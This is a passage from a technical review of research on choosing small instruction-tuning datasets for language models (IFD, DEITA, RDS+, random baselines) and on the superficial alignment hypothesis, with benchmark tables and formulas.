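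Going from 3 to 15 epochs increases both the number of updates and the number of times the model sees each example, so Moon and colleagues' test can't separate their effects. Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of updates fixed and still found a large benefit from repetition, though they trained on long reasoning solutions rather than answers to everyday requests.

Moon and colleagues recommend comparing datasets by training on each under the best setting available. When they did this, they found that Alpaca-1k-longest "can arguably be considered superior" to LIMA, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues. Their judge was GPT-4o, which hardly rewards padding and which they told to ignore length, so their result is better evidence against simple length bias than the original comparison with LIMA.

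This evidence is still tentative. The best settings beat the reference by small margins, 100 wins to 73 for Alpaca-1k-longest and 91 to 82 for LIMA, and some of that is luck, because Moon and colleagues picked them after seeing the results. The best setting also depends on the base model. One setting lost to the reference with Llama-2-7B but beat it by 129 wins to 45 with Mistral-7B trained on Alpaca-1k-longest. The choice of judge matters too, as GPT-4o's results had a correlation of only 0.56 with those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

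## Choosing examples from larger pools, and the comparison with random choice

Zhao and colleagues proposed choosing examples by response length as a baseline for more elaborate methods, of which researchers have developed dozens. Most of these methods score every example in a pool and keep those with the highest scores. Their developers usually compare the chosen subset with the full pool. Studies that also compare it with a randomly chosen subset differ on whether the scores help.

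### Instruction-following difficulty (IFD)

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, wanted to score examples without a grader such as ChatGPT, using only the model they were going to train. Their score, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), divides the model's average loss per token on the response when it sees the instruction by its loss on the same response alone:

IFD = L(response | instruction) / L(response)

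Suppose the instruction asks for the capital of France and the response is the single token "Paris". Without the instruction, the model might give that token a probability of 0.001, a loss of 6.9. With the instruction, the probability might be 0.9 and the loss 0.1, so IFD is about 0.015. When the response is a short story, the instruction only sets the topic. If it raises the typical token's probability from 0.20 to 0.25, the loss falls from 1.61 to 1.39 and IFD is 0.86.

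The method would keep the story and discard the question about France, on the theory that a model has the most to learn from examples where the instruction helps it least in predicting the response. It also discards examples with an IFD above 1, where the instruction makes the response harder to predict, because the instruction and response probably don't match.

Li and colleagues first trained the base model briefly on 1,000 varied examples to give it some ability to follow instructions, then used it to score the examples in the pool. LLaMA 7B trained on the top 5% of Alpaca beat the official Alpaca model. Three people compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts, and by majority vote the 5% model won 49, tied 25 and lost 26. Models trained on random subsets of 5%, 10% and 15% lost to the model trained on the full dataset when ChatGPT judged. However, the 5% model scored 36.5 on MMLU,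 compared with 41.7 for the official Alpaca model. AlpaGasus showed a similar but smaller loss.

IFD also has technical weaknesses. In one example from *T-SHIRT*, replacing "average" with "mean" in an instruction made the score drop sharply. If the instruction hardly affects any token of the response, IFD is about 0.99, close to the best score, although such an example can teach the model little about following instructions. *T-SHIRT*'s method leaves the least affected tokens out of the calculation and selects examples whose scores stay high and stable when it adds noise to the text's numerical representation.

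Later studies, including *T-SHIRT*, often calculate IFD as a ratio of perplexities instead of losses, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose the instruction lowers the loss on one response from 3.0 to 2.4 and on another from 1.0 to 0.7. The first response has the higher IFD when it is calculated from losses (0.80 against 0.70) but the lower IFD when it is calculated from perplexities (0.55 against 0.74). Two studies that both use IFD may therefore have chosen different examples.

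### DEITA: complexity, quality and diversity

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, scored the complexity and quality of examples separately. Their method, DEITA, addresses the tendency of graders like the one in AlpaGasus to give most examples similar grades.

Liu and colleagues took 2,000 Alpaca examples and had ChatGPT make each instruction harder five times in a row, for instance by adding constraints or reasoning steps. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six versions in one prompt, which made small differences easier to detect. They trained LLaMA 7B to predict these scores so they could score a large pool without paying for ChatGPT. They built the quality scorer the same way, except that ChatGPT improved the response instead of making the instruction harder.

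An example's overall score is

score = complexity × quality

so an example with scores of 4 and 5 ranks above one with 6 and 3. The method then goes down the ranking and adds an example only if it differs enough from those already chosen. It measures this using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers.

Mistral-7B scored 7.22 on MT-Bench after training on 6,000 examples chosen from a pool of 300,000. Liu and colleagues report that their models matched or beat the best open assistants of the time, which were trained on more than ten times as much data.

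Du, Zong and Zhang (2023), in *MoDS*, added a criterion they call necessity. They fine-tuned a model on a small set of good and varied examples, had it answer the remaining good instructions, and added some of those it answered badly. Training on 4,000 examples chosen this way gave a better model than training on the whole pool of 214,526.

### RDS+: similarity to the target tasks

Neither IFD nor DEITA takes account of what the finished model is for. RDS+, a method from Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, starts from a few dozen to a few hundred sample questions and answers for a target task and looks for similar examples in the pool:

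1. The base model reads each sample and each pool example, and the method combines its internal representations of the tokens into one embedding, e = Σ wᵢhᵢ / Σ wᵢ. Here hᵢ is the last layer's representation of the i-th token, and the weight wᵢ depends on the token's position.
2. The method calculates the cosine similarity between each sample q and each pool example x, which is e(q) · e(x) / (‖e(q)‖ ‖e(x)‖). It is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction.
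3. It goes through the samples in turn, each time taking the most similar example that is still available, until the set is large enough.

If the model has several target tasks, the method takes examples for each task in turn. This prevents a task with many close matches from filling the whole set.

### Small subsets of Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4

Two recent studies support selection from pools like Alpaca. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, test whether examples that help a model when they appear in its prompt are also good for training. For each candidate, they find five related but varied and difficult examples, called probes. They then measure how much IFD falls on each probe when the candidate stands before it in the prompt:

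influence = IFD(probe) − IFD(probe | candidate)

The method averages the five results, giving more weight to the less similar probes, and keeps the highest-scoring 10% of the pool while skipping near-duplicates.

On Alpaca-GPT4, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, these subsets beat the full dataset with winning scores of 1.215 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.261 for Mistral-7B. Han and Huang describe these as improvements of 21.5% and 26.1%, meaning that wins exceeded losses by those shares of the prompts. Subsets of WizardLM, a dataset of instructions that ChatGPT had made harder, scored 1.169 and 1.308.

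Plain IFD did almost as well on Alpaca-GPT4, with 1.198 and 1.248, though it seems to have chosen quite different examples. The top tenth by IFD and the top tenth by unweighted influence had only 10.1% of their examples in common, about what two unrelated rankings would share. Perhaps many different small subsets would have beaten the full dataset, but Han and Huang's main experiments have no random baseline to check this.

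The length of the answers may also have helped. On AlpacaEval 2.0 with the length correction, training on the selected subset beat training on the full dataset in only two of four combinations of model and dataset. One of the two losses is doubtful, because the paper reports identical full-data scores for Llama and Mistral on Alpaca-GPT4, probably by mistake.

Han and Huang did include a random baseline in a medical experiment, with each subset containing 30% of the pool. Their selection method beat random choice in all six comparisons, sometimes by a very wide margin. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.3 on medical MMLU questions when trained on the selected subset, 45.7 when trained on the random one, and 71.3 when trained on the full data. A random 30% of a dataset should not normally do that much worse than the whole, so the low score may come from a failed training run or badly formatted answers.

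Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, did compare their method with random choice on Alpaca. They look for examples that the model finds no easier after seeing a similar one:

score = L(response | instruction, most similar example) − L(response | instruction)

The LLaMA 7B experiments used subsets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 15% of Alpaca. Models trained on random subsets always lost to the model trained on all of Alpaca, while models trained on the highest-scoring subsets always beat it. With Llama-2-7B, the top 1% (520 examples) gave an overall winning score of 1.127, and the top 15% gave 1.248.

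All these models trained for three epochs in batches of 128, so a 1% subset gave 12 updates and the full dataset 1,219. The smallest random subsets may have done worse because the model had hardly begun to learn. Undertraining can't explain why the high-scoring subsets did better than random ones, which had the same number of updates. But the lowest-scoring examples were typically small tasks such as correcting punctuation, while the high-scoring ones included stories and explanations, so selecting by score may help partly because it favors longer responses.

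The experiments in *T-SHIRT* give a different picture of random choice. They used 5% subsets of Alpaca-GPT4 and eight tests. Because the random subset's mathematics score with Qwen2.5 was suspiciously low, the table also gives averages without GSM8K, calculated from the published results:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, all eight tests | Llama 3.1 8B, without GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B, all eight tests | Qwen2.5 7B, without GSM8K |
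|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca-GPT4 | 42.2 | 43.6 | 52.5 | 49.0 |
| Random 5% | 43.0 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.1 |
| DEITA | 45.6 | 45.5 | 56.0 | 52.2 |
| IFD | 46.9 | 46.3 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Longest responses | 46.8 | 46.2 | 56.9 | 52.9 |
| *T-SHIRT*'s method | 47.7 | 46.8 | 57.5 | 53.3 |

Outside mathematics, training on a random 5% of the data worked better than training on the full dataset with both base models. With Qwen2.5, random choice achieved most of the improvement that any selection method did. Choosing by length worked about as well as choosing by IFD.

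Random subsets may do better here than in Jiang and colleagues' study because the base models are newer. LLaMA 7B had a lot to gain from more training on Alpaca. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 are much stronger, and long training on GPT-4's answers from 2023 may take away some of what they can already do. No one has tested this by running the same experiment on old and new base models.

### Selecting from millions of examples

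Developers of current assistants choose from much larger pools. Ivison and colleagues used the data that the Allen Institute for AI had considered for Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 before reducing it to a balanced mixture. The Tülu 2 pool has 5.8 million examples, mostly from FLAN, a collection of academic tasks, and Open Orca, in which GPT models answer FLAN's questions with explanations.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and averaged the results of seven tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, code, reading and open-ended answers:

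| Selection method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Similarity, GTR embeddings | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Similarity, NV-Embed embeddings | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Random, equal numbers from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Medium perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
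| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |

At the largest size, only RDS+ and one other similarity method beat balanced random choice. IFD scored almost 12 points below balanced random choice. All the sets in a column have the same number of examples, and the models trained for two epochs, so the number of updates can't explain these differences.

The first two columns show the effect of pool size, because the smaller pool is a sample of the larger one. Ivison and colleagues report that most methods did worse with the larger pool, but some of the drops are too small to mean much. Balanced random choice also dropped by 1.1 points. Only IFD and highest perplexity clearly did worse, dropping by 2.9 and 3.8 points. This is probably because the top 10,000 examples are the most extreme 5% of the small pool but the most extreme 0.2% of the large one. If very high scores often indicate odd or broken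 examples, these methods select more of them from the larger pool, whereas RDS+ finds closer matches to the target task.

RDS+ has an advantage in this comparison because it starts with samples that resemble the test questions, which IFD and random choice don't use. To test RDS+ without this advantage, Ivison and colleagues replaced the samples with prompts from Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests that was not one of the seven tests, and the average was still 50.4.

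They then repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and 939,000 examples from the Tülu 3 pool. RDS+ with task samples scored 76.1 and balanced random choice 74.7, but RDS+ with Arena-Hard prompts scored only 67.3. Similarity is therefore a good criterion when developers can describe the tasks they care about, but less reliable otherwise. Random choice also beat the official Tülu 3 mixture (73.3), which its developers had put a lot of work into balancing.

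Ivison and colleagues tested sets of up to 2.5 million examples, and RDS+ beat balanced random choice at every size. With 326,000 examples, about 6% of the pool, it matched training on the whole pool, and with more than a million it did better. But RDS+ requires the base model to process the entire pool first. When that computation is included, RDS+ became a better use of resources than random choice only at about 326,000 examples.

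### Coverage against difficulty

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) suggest in *Rethinking Data Selection* that random choice is hard to beat because a random subset contains every common kind of example in roughly the same proportions as the full pool, whereas a subset of the hardest examples may come from only a few parts of it.

Pandia and colleagues tested five difficulty scores on three multiple-choice datasets about everyday situations, with Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B as base models. One of the scores, closely related to IFD, compares a model fine-tuned with the questions to one fine-tuned on the answers alone. IFD itself was not tested. Random choice was often the best method and competitive at every subset size from 1% to 75%.

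To measure coverage, Pandia and colleagues grouped the examples into clusters by their embeddings. They then compared P, the share of the pool in each cluster, with Q, the share of the subset in each cluster, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2 and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P log(P/M)

If a pool is half mathematics and half conversation, a subset with the same split has a divergence of 0, and a subset with only conversation has a divergence of about 0.22. Random subsets always had the lowest divergence. Accuracy tended to fall as divergence rose, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

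These correlations probably overstate the importance of coverage, because they combine subsets of different sizes. A subset with 75% of the pool is bound to resemble the pool more than one with 1%, and it gives the model more examples to learn from. Pandia and colleagues say they have not established causation.

A better test is to choose examples for coverage alone. Pandia and colleagues divided the pool into as many clusters as they wanted examples, then picked one example at random from each. This did about as well as random choice on the three question datasets, as expected if random subsets already cover a uniform pool. Li and colleagues had already found that choosing only for diversity worked no better than random choice on Alpaca. Picking the hardest example in each cluster instead of a random one didn't help, and it made results worse with small subsets.

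Coverage should matter more in a mixed pool, so they repeated the test on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3. These are some of the results for OLMo 2 7B:

| Test | Method | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Coverage | 61.6 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
| | Random | 60.9 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.7 | |
| | Highest perplexity | 61.6 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 61.7 | |
| BBH (reasoning) | Coverage | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 48.4 | 48.5 |
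| | Random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 48.2 | |
| | Highest perplexity | 11.5 | 47.2 | 48.7 | 48.3 | |
| HumanEval (programming) | Coverage | 30.5 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 40.2 | 45.9 |
| | Random | 30.8 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 37.5 | |
| | Highest perplexity | 6.5 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 31.4 | |

Choosing examples for coverage had a small but steady advantage over random choice on MMLU, and no consistent advantage on the other two tests. Choosing difficult examples hurt the model most when the subsets were smallest. A model trained on the 500 examples with the highest perplexity solved 11.5% of the reasoning problems, while models trained on the other 500-example subsets in the table solved about 48%. The evidence against choosing only difficult examples is therefore stronger than the evidence that choosing for coverage beats random choice.

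Most of the difficulty scores in this study are also impractical, since calculating them requires training on the full dataset first.

### Noise in the pool

Liu and colleagues chose 6,000 examples from each of two pools. The cleaner one combined 300,000 examples from datasets behind successful assistants. The noisier one had 100,000 examples, about half of them from Alpaca and the rest from Dolly, Open Assistant and FLAN. These are the MT-Bench scores of LLaMA 13B after training on each selection:

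| Selection method | Cleaner pool | Noisier pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Highest perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| AlpaGasus's method (from 50,000 examples) | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| DEITA's complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| DEITA's quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |

The choice of method matters much more in the noisier pool. In that pool, selection by DEITA's quality score did 0.74 points better than random choice, and selection by IFD did 2.47 points worse. In the cleaner pool, DEITA's method did 0.35 points better than random choice and IFD did 0.07 points worse. AlpaGasus's method did worse than random choice in both pools, although Chen and colleagues had found that it did better within Alpaca. The random baseline is uncertain, since a random selection from the noisier pool scored only 4.34 in a separate experiment on diversity.

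IFD's failure on the noisier pool can't be due to pool size, because that pool was the smaller one. Errors in the data may not be the cause either, because the pools also differ in their tasks and in the style of their responses. For instance, the highest-perplexity examples typically had very short responses. None of these studies ran the cleaner test of adding known errors to one pool and repeating the selection.

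### The type of test

A model trained on selected examples can beat one trained on random examples on one test and do much worse on another. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment with 326,000 examples, the model trained on IFD's selection had an AlpacaEval win rate of 57.4%, compared with 43.2% for balanced random choice and 45.6% for RDS+. On SQuAD, where the answer is a few words from a supplied passage, the same model scored 17.0, while the model trained on random examples scored 87.9. Ivison and colleagues link the AlpacaEval result to IFD's tendency to select text from GPT models. The SQuAD score may be so low because the model wrote full sentences where the test expects a phrase.

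A study that used only AlpacaEval would have reported IFD as a success, and the studies with the best results for small subsets of Alpaca relied heavily on judges. The results for Han and Huang's own models also depend on whether a judge scores the answers. On IFEval, which needs no judge, training on the full dataset beat every selection method in all four combinations of model and dataset. Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.8 when trained on all of Alpaca-GPT4 and 42.4 when trained on their 10% subset. They conclude that the amount of data matters more for following instructions precisely than it does for answer quality. However, training on the full dataset also gave the model ten times as many updates, which could also have improved its instruction following.

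### The number of updates

In *Train on Validation (ToV)*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025) removed this difference by giving every model 1,024 updates. Models trained on 1,024 examples made 16 passes through them, and those trained on 8,192 made two. The pools came from Alpaca, Alpaca-GPT4 and SlimOrca (a filtered version of Open Orca), and the base model was Llama 3 8B.

Like RDS+, their method uses samples of the target data. It relies on a symmetry in how models learn. For one small training step on example x with learning rate η, the loss on another example z falls by approximately

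η ∇ℓ(x) · ∇ℓ(z)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Swapping x and z changes nothing, so training on z should help with x as much as training on x helps with z. Instead of trying out every pool example, Jain and colleagues trained briefly on the target samples and looked for the pool examples whose predictions changed most. They filled half of each set with these and the other half at random.

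With 8,192 examples, Jain and colleagues' selection method gave a lower loss on held-out target data than random choice in all five combinations of pool and target, averaged over ten runs. They tuned the learning rate for random choice, which if anything disadvantaged their own method. So selection can help even when training length is fixed. A good selection could lower the loss as much as doubling the number of examples did, which suggests that more distinct examples also help when the number of updates stays the same. But Jain and colleagues measured only the loss, and LIMA showed that held-out loss and the judged quality of answers can move in opposite directions.

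The gain was small when the pool and the target both came from SlimOrca, because randomly chosen examples already resembled the target data.

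## What a small dataset teaches: style, knowledge and skills

A thousand examples can be enough only if the model has little left to learn from fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues stated this assumption as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment mainly gives it the right style and format.

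Researchers have since argued about two forms of the superficial alignment hypothesis. The weak form is that a few examples are enough to make a base model answer in the style of a chat assistant. The strong form is that further training adds no ability, however many examples it uses. LIMA is good evidence for the weak form but poor evidence for the strong form, because a model that chats well after 1,000 examples may still get better at mathematics after 10,000.

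### Three examples in a prompt

If a base model already has the abilities of an assistant, a good prompt might bring them out without further training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues looked for evidence of this in two ways in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023).

Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's assistant version of Llama-2-7B, first answered 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the assistant had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The largest differences between the models were mostly in words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember".

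These percentages make the base model look better than it is, because it always continues text that the assistant has begun. On its own, it might never have started the answer. Agreement also becomes less likely over longer stretches of text. If the two models had a 77.7% chance of agreeing on each token, independently of the others, they would agree on ten in a row only 8% of the time.

For the second test, Lin and colleagues left the base model's parameters alone and put a system prompt and three worked examples in front of every request, about 1,000 tokens in total. They wrote the example answers in the style of an assistant, with a friendly restatement of the question, a numbered list and a closing summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. These are the averages for the method, which they called URIAL:

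| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL | Fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (Chat), 4.46 (Vicuna) |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (Instruct) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (Chat) |

Three examples in a prompt gave the two stronger base models better scores than their official fine-tuning did. Llama-2-7B still scored slightly below its tuned versions.

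Much of the effect came from style. With plainly written examples in the prompt and no system prompt, Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18. Even its factuality score was lower, at 3.56 against 4.16, although its knowledge was the same. Either the model conveys more of what it knows when it writes in the fuller style, or the judge overrated the accuracy of well-presented answers.

Lin and colleagues accept that tasks such as coding and mathematics may still need fine-tuning. The open models they tested were weak at both, with or without URIAL.

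### The imitation critique

In May 2023, the month LIMA appeared, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* how easily style can hide a lack of knowledge. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

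The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the model trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. In one published example, a question about reinforcement learning, the imitation model's answer has an overview, a list of differences and a summary, like ChatGPT's, but its content is wrong throughout.

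Tests with fixed answers gave a very different picture. Scores for knowledge and coding stayed flat or fell as the researchers added conversations. Training on 6,000 short factual questions and answers, which ChatGPT had written to resemble those in the Natural Questions test, worked much better:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B on Natural Questions | LLaMA 13B on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
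| ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 similar questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted data closed about a third of the gap for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger one. However, the test accepts only an exact match with a short reference answer, so the fall and the rise in scores don't measure knowledge alone. A model trained on conversations may lose points by writing a full sentence, and a model trained on answers of a few words may gain points by writing less.

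Gudibande and colleagues criticize the idea that a small model can catch up with ChatGPT by copying its answers. This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues. Both groups regard pretraining as the main source of a model's abilities, so Gudibande and colleagues recommend building better base models over collecting more imitation data.

### Mathematics and multi-step questions

Jha and colleagues found that judges liked models fine-tuned on LIMA, but that these models, like the imitation models, trailed on benchmarks. The main cause was the choice of examples, because small random subsets of MosaicML's more academic data did as well on benchmarks as the full datasets. Adding LIMA to those subsets improved the judged answers and kept the benchmark scores close to that level. A few thousand examples were therefore enough to do well with judges and on benchmarks, provided the dataset included both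 LIMA's style of example and the more academic kind.

The direct challenge to the strong form came a year later. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families and trained them on growing amounts of data for one skill at a time. The skills were school mathematics, coding, following instructions, and multihop questions, which require combining two facts. Scores kept rising up to the largest sets, which had 2,700 to 15,000 examples, and roughly followed a power law:

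P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant fitted to the results. If b were 4, ten times as much data would multiply the score by about 1.8, raising 30% to 53%. Another tenfold increase would raise it to about 95%, and a third would put it above 100%, which is impossible, so the law can only describe part of the curve.

All the models trained for three epochs, so those with more examples also trained for longer. A model with 100 mathematics problems trained on 300, counting repeats, while one with the full set of 7,500 trained on 22,500. Kopiczko and colleagues and Moon and colleagues both found large gains from extra epochs on small datasets, so part of the rise may come from longer training instead of new examples.

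Another experiment used the same number of examples on both sides. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 examples of the skill in question, then had GPT-4o compare the answers:

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA | Accuracy, task examples | Judge prefers LIMA | Judge prefers task examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
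| Multihop questions (SubQA) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge preferred the less accurate model. The scores in the table imply that only the model trained on mathematics was right on at least 31.8% of the questions, yet the judge preferred LIMA's answer on all but 15.6% of the full set. If it judged the same answers that were scored for accuracy, it preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the questions. On the multihop questions, the judge preferred the more accurate model, so win rates aren't always misleading.

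The measured accuracy gap may be somewhat inflated. The LIMA model was trained for only three epochs, whereas Zhou and colleagues trained theirs for up to 15. The other model also learned the layout of the benchmark's answers from its mathematics examples.

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes to separate formatting errors from reasoning errors. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall as the dataset grew. The total number of mistakes closely tracked the number of reasoning errors (r² of 0.98 in mathematics and 0.99 on multihop questions for Llama 3 8B). A wrong answer to a word problem nearly always contains a reasoning error, so this correlation is a weaker result than the early levelling-off of formatting errors.

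### Learning new facts and using them

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and wrote two questions about each. One event was that Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The direct question is which artist had that song, and the multihop question is who that artist's father is.

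They compared the base model with a copy that they had first trained on 2,700 older questions, to recall the relevant event and then reason step by step. These are the scores on the 100 multihop questions:

| Model | No information about the event | After fine-tuning on the events | Event supplied in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Base model trained on LIMA | – | – | 48 |
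| Base model trained on multihop questions | 27 | 55 | 71 |

Fine-tuning on the events taught the model new facts, and it could use some of them to answer questions it had never seen. It used them much better if it had already been trained on that kind of reasoning.

The last column roughly separates style from skill, because every model was given the relevant fact. Training on LIMA raised the score by 14 points, presumably by teaching the model to answer questions at all, while training on multihop questions raised it by 37. So general assistant training accounts for somewhat over a third of the improvement. The other 23 points are too many to be chance, but some of them could come from the answer layout, which the multihop examples also taught.

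A defender of the strong form of the hypothesis could reply that the model could already combine two facts and that the 2,700 examples only taught it to do so reliably. The experiment can't settle this, because the hypothesis doesn't include a definition of "capabilities".

### More than 1,000 fine-tuned models

To find which properties of a dataset matter beyond a single skill, Harada and colleagues carried out 1,070 training runs with 12 base models and ten datasets for chat, code, mathematics and academic tasks. In many models and tasks, benchmark scores rose more after fine-tuning when the dataset had lower perplexity for the base model, meaning that the model could already predict the text better.

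Similarity to the benchmark was a much weaker predictor of the gains. Harada and colleagues measured it with BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's internal representations of their words. The correlation was 0.112, which would account for about 1% of the variation and was not statistically significant. The average length of the examples correlated only modestly with the gains.

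Relevant examples can still help. The two mathematics datasets especially raised mathematics scores, and one of the code datasets, Magicoder, raised coding scores and several others. BERTScore probably misses this kind of relevance, since a worked solution and a test question can involve the same skill without looking alike.

The perplexity result may also partly reflect answer style, since it rests on only ten datasets and three of them came from FLAN, the collection of academic tasks. FLAN lowered most scores, and its answers are often very short, which tends to make them hard to predict and also teaches a model to answer without showing its working. However, results from Zhang and colleagues' GRAPE method, which picks the most predictable of several responses to the same instruction, are consistent with the perplexity result.

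All the training examples were in English, but gains on MMLU came with gains on its Chinese and Japanese versions. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis particularly well, because a thousand English examples can hardly have taught the models facts in Japanese. More likely, they taught the models to answer questions, which let them use what they had learned in pretraining.

Harada and colleagues found no consistent advantage for 20,000 examples over 1,000, while Raghavendra and colleagues found steady gains from more data. Raghavendra's team trained and tested on the same skill, whereas Harada's team mostly paired datasets with benchmarks that didn't match them, so extra examples had less chance to help. Harada's team also trained longer on the small sets, usually for ten epochs in batches of 32, or about 313 updates. More data is most likely to help when a developer wants a particular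 skill and has examples of it.

### The hypothesis measured in bytes

A paper from February 2026 tries to make the hypothesis precise enough to test. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on it. If the program can use a model's parameters θ free of charge, the definition becomes

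C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on task T, using θ, ≥ δ }

where P is a program and δ is the target score. A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would have to be very long, because it must handle language as well as arithmetic. With a pretrained model at hand it may need only a few lines. In these terms, the hypothesis is that for many complex tasks, access to a pretrained model makes a short program sufficient.

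Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs in three ways:

- A prompt program contains a compressed prompt and runs the model on it.
- A data program contains compressed training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then runs it.
- An adapter program contains a small set of extra parameters that modify the model.

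The count included the Python script and everything stored with it, but not standard software libraries. The model itself does the compression, and a token it gives probability p takes up −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 0.9 takes up 0.15 bits, while one with a probability of 0.01 takes up 6.6. Predictable examples therefore take little space to store, just as they add little to the training loss.

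The researchers used three base models, Olmo3 7B, Olmo3 32B and SmolLM3 3B. On GSM8K these scored between 2.6% and 29.6% before adaptation. Olmo3 7B scored 22.6 on translation from English to French, as measured by BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. Some of the results after adaptation:

| Model | Task | Score | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 7B | translation | 34.4 | 499 bytes |
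| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | 72.2% | 545 bytes |
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | 78.4% | about 151 kilobytes |
| Olmo3 7B | GSM8K | 67.6% (its best) | about 625 kilobytes |
| Olmo3 7B | IFEval | 68.5% (its best) | about 3.1 megabytes |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 58.4% (its best) | about 6.2 gigabytes |

The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and the script alone takes up 463 bytes of a prompt program. If the 545-byte program was one of them, about 82 bytes of compressed text raised the model's accuracy to 72.2%. So little text can't have taught it arithmetic. It probably showed the model what kind of answer the test required. If so, the scores before adaptation greatly understated what the models could do.

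Improving further, from 72.2% to 78.4%, took a program nearly 280 times as long, and SmolLM3 reached its best score only with a program about as large as the model itself. This is compatible with Raghavendra and colleagues' rising curves. Both results fit the new definition, because a task can have low complexity at 70% accuracy and high complexity at 80%.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues choose not to specify how short a program or how high a score the hypothesis requires, so it is hard to see what result would refute it. Program length also doesn't measure the work of finding the program. An adapter of a few hundred kilobytes may have been trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, so its small size does not imply that a small dataset would have been enough.

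The paper also compares pretrained models with the assistants their developers made from them. Programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved the assistants any further. Full post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) apparently made the models' abilities much easier to reach. But the estimates are upper limits, because an undiscovered short program might do as much for the pretrained models.

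Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K, and no program the researchers tried got the pretrained model close to 82.8%. This seems to be evidence against the strong form, but two other causes may have contributed to the gain. The post-training data included questions based on GSM8K's training set. SmolLM3's developers also trained it on another 3.2 trillion tokens between the first stage of pretraining and post-training, and in most of the paper's experiments "pretrained" means the model at the end of that first stage.

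### Small datasets for long reasoning

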